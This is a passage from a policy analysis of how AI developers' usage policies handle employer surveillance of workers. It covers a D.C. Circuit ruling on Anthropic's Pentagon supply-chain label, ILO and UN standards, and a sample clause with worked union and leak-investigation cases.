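The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on September 25, ruling 2–1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the act covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing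 an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to require intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, in line with nearby words such as "sabotage". She thought the statute was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

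The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two decisions can stand together. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

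Neither court decided whether a developer should go beyond the law. But for now, the appeals ruling makes it riskier for an American developer to do so in a government contract, because it could lose both the contract and the business of other military contractors.

### What carries over to private employers

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and a clause like World Labs' both let the customer do whatever the law hasn't yet forbidden, so the objections to one apply to the other. The problem with OpenAI's wording also arises when a developer begins a ban on covert monitoring with "consistent with applicable law", because an employer can then argue that lawful covert monitoring is allowed.

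The government's best argument doesn't apply to employers. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to a Congress that controls its budget, so it has some claim to speak for the public when it asks a supplier to respect its decisions. An employer can invoke the authority of the legislature that allowed the monitoring, but the decision to search for union supporters is its own, and it has no claim to speak for the public in making it.

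Employers don't pose the same risk of retaliation either. An employer that dislikes Anthropic's tracking clause can buy another model, but it can't order every other company to stop dealing with Anthropic. Losing a tool partway through an office leak inquiry is also much less serious than losing one during a military operation, since most leak inquiries can wait a few days.

Anthropic's position in the dispute is also a poor guide to its position on employers. In the dispute, it insisted on protecting Americans from *mass* surveillance but accepted much other intelligence work. Its commercial policy protects "a person", which includes a single accountant in Dubai.

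### Using both clauses, or the stricter of the two

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to include both kinds of clause. Microsoft, for example, bans unlawful tracking in one item and persistent tracking without valid consent in the next. Each clause covers gaps in the other, but customers must satisfy both, so a search that German law would allow is still banned if the consent clause prohibits it.

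A developer could also tell customers to follow whichever standard is stricter. This usually leads to the same result, but it can conflict with laws that *require* monitoring. American and European financial regulators, for example, require some firms to record or review certain staff communications. A strict consent rule would forbid a broker from using the model for this required monitoring.

In its requirements for high-risk recommendations, Anthropic tells users to "always default to following local laws" if those laws conflict with the requirements or add to them. This is sensible for requirements about human review, but in a surveillance clause it would let a government remove the protection by ordering employers to spy. The instruction applies only to the high-risk requirements, so the tracking clause has no rule for conflicts with local law.

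A policy can also defer to the law only where the courts are fair and independent. Microsoft partly does this in its ban on inferring sensitive information. The ban exempts lawful use by public authorities, but for an official subject to judicial oversight, it also requires "a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary". A developer could similarly accept local law on employee monitoring only where workers can enforce their rights in court. It would then have to decide which countries qualify. Publishing the list would offend governments, but customers would have to guess without it.

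### An international benchmark

A developer can use international standards to go beyond local law without relying entirely on its own values. Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights "over and above compliance with national laws" and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships. A developer has such a link to harm when a customer uses its model to hunt for organizers. If local law conflicts with international human rights, the principles still require the company to look for ways to honor those rights.

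The Guiding Principles aren't binding and are too general to decide a case about chat messages. They refer to more specific standards, including the principles behind the ILO's conventions 87 and 98. Convention 87 gives workers "without distinction whatsoever" the right to form and join organizations, though countries may decide how far it applies to the police and armed forces. A clause based on it would cover the contractors and supervisors whom American labor law excludes.

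Neither convention mentions surveillance, so an employer could claim that a secret list harms nobody until it acts on the list. The democratic objection also applies, because the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates haven't ratified both conventions. A developer that applied them in those countries would hold customers to treaties their governments had declined to join. The developer could reply that all three countries belong to the ILO, which declared in 1998 that membership itself obliges countries to respect freedom of association, even if they haven't ratified the conventions.

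The ILO's code of practice *Protection of Workers' Personal Data* (1997) fits the running cases more closely. Employers should tell workers in advance why, when and how they will be monitored, and consult workers' representatives before introducing electronic monitoring. Under the code, workers can't waive their privacy rights, so they wouldn't lose them by signing an employment contract.

A developer shouldn't copy the whole code, though. It permits secret monitoring if national law allows it, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a crime or other serious wrongdoing. Either condition is enough, so an American employer that may lawfully read stored messages in secret needs no suspicion. The code also lets employers collect data on union activity where a law or collective agreement allows it. It therefore depends on local law at the two points that matter most here, even though many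 people would cite it as a standard above local law.

### Named purposes, conditions and exceptions

A developer could instead name the purposes it considers unacceptable, such as identifying union supporters or whistleblowers. Such a ban would make clear to employers what they may not do, and would distinguish the union case from the leak case, which a consent rule can't do. But employers can disguise their purpose. A ban on identifying union supporters could also cover a union that uses a model to work out which of its members might volunteer as organizers, so it should apply only to employers and those acting for them.

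Conditions suit investigations better. A developer could allow a search if the employer gives notice, keeps the search narrow and has someone independent review it. European courts already apply similar conditions, so a large company will know how to meet them. They are a burden for a small company, and a reviewer on the employer's payroll may not be very independent.

Case-by-case exceptions are the most flexible option. When OpenAI considers one, it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and it may require written terms that apply only to that partner and use. Its examples concern national security and law enforcement, but "specific partners" could include a company with an unusual investigation. National security and intelligence uses already needed OpenAI's approval, and the November 2026 policy added law enforcement.

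Anthropic tailors restrictions only for certain government customers. The restrictions must suit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", and Anthropic must judge the remaining safeguards adequate. An employer has no public mission or legal authorities in this sense, so it cannot get tailored restrictions.

Exceptions move the decision from a published rule to a private negotiation. The people affected usually can't find out that an exception exists, so they can't object to it. Exceptions can also be slow. In March 2026 a Pentagon official complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Employers seldom need an answer in minutes, but a developer with a million business customers couldn't handle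 exception requests from all of them by phone.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration. It combines a lawfulness-keyed rule with a standalone ban on two purposes, and lets employers investigate under conditions.

1. You may not use the service to monitor or profile anyone in breach of any law that applies to the monitoring.
2. If you are an employer or act for one, you may not use the service to identify workers who support or organize a union. You also may not use it to identify people who have reported suspected wrongdoing to an authority, through an internal channel or, where the public faces serious danger, to the press. Neither local law nor consent lifts this ban. You may process a worker's union membership at that worker's request, for example to pay dues.
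3. You may not use the service to monitor or profile identifiable workers unless you have first told them what data you will examine, why and over what period.
4. You may search without that notice if you have recorded specific facts that point to serious wrongdoing and you search only the people, data and dates to which those facts point. Someone with no stake in the outcome must approve the search, see the results first and withhold the name of anyone protected by rule 2. You must tell the people concerned about the search as soon as this would no longer endanger the investigation.
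5. Rule 3 does not apply to automated security checks that treat all accounts alike, or to monitoring that a law requires.

Rule 1 refers to any law that applies to the monitoring, so a manager in Chicago can't avoid German law by arguing over what "your jurisdiction" means. Rule 5 lets a broker keep the records its regulator requires, but a government can't use rule 5 to order a search for organizers, because rule 2 has no such exception.

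The table applies the clause to the two running cases and some variations.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| List the likely union organizers | Rule 2 forbids it in all four countries |
| Secretly rank employees by how often they discuss pay, supposedly for a survey | Rule 3 forbids it, even if the employer hides its purpose |
| Rate sites by their risk of unionizing, without names | Often permitted, unless rule 1 applies |
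| Find out who opened the leaked battery report in the two weeks before publication | Permitted under rule 4 if local law allows it |
| Read a few days of one suspect's work email | Permitted under rule 4, though rule 1 may forbid it in the Emirates |
| Search a year of everyone's messages for contact with reporters | Forbidden, because it is too broad for rule 4 |
| Name the author of an anonymous complaint to the hotline | Rule 2 forbids it |

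In the union case, the clause protects an organizer in Dubai as much as one in Munich, whether the agent reads private chats or public posts. But it doesn't cover the site ratings. A developer could close that gap by banning searches for *where* workers are organizing as well as who they are, but that might also stop an employer from asking which sites already have a union contract.

The leak case is harder. Suppose the agent narrows the twelve people who opened the battery report to one engineer, and the reviewer learns that she leaked it because the batteries catch fire in people's homes. Rule 4 requires the reviewer to keep her name from the managers. They will object that they paid for an investigation and can't use the result, and that the reviewer may be wrong about the danger. Even without her name, the managers may guess who she is because only twelve people opened the report, particularly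 if the reviewer announces that the leaker is protected and the other eleven then say it wasn't them.

If the leaker is the man with a job offer from a competitor, the reviewer can give his name to the managers. Anthropic's tracking clause would have blocked the search of his mailbox without his consent, so the sample clause is more permissive. It is also more permissive about announced monitoring. Rule 3 requires notice because employees can seldom refuse freely, and a specific notice at least lets them take private conversations elsewhere. But where local law allows it, an employer could announce that an agent will read every message for the next year and go ahead over everyone's objections. A developer that finds this unacceptable could require all monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, as the GDPR does. Its customers would then have to make the same uncertain judgment about their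 own searches that German employers make now.
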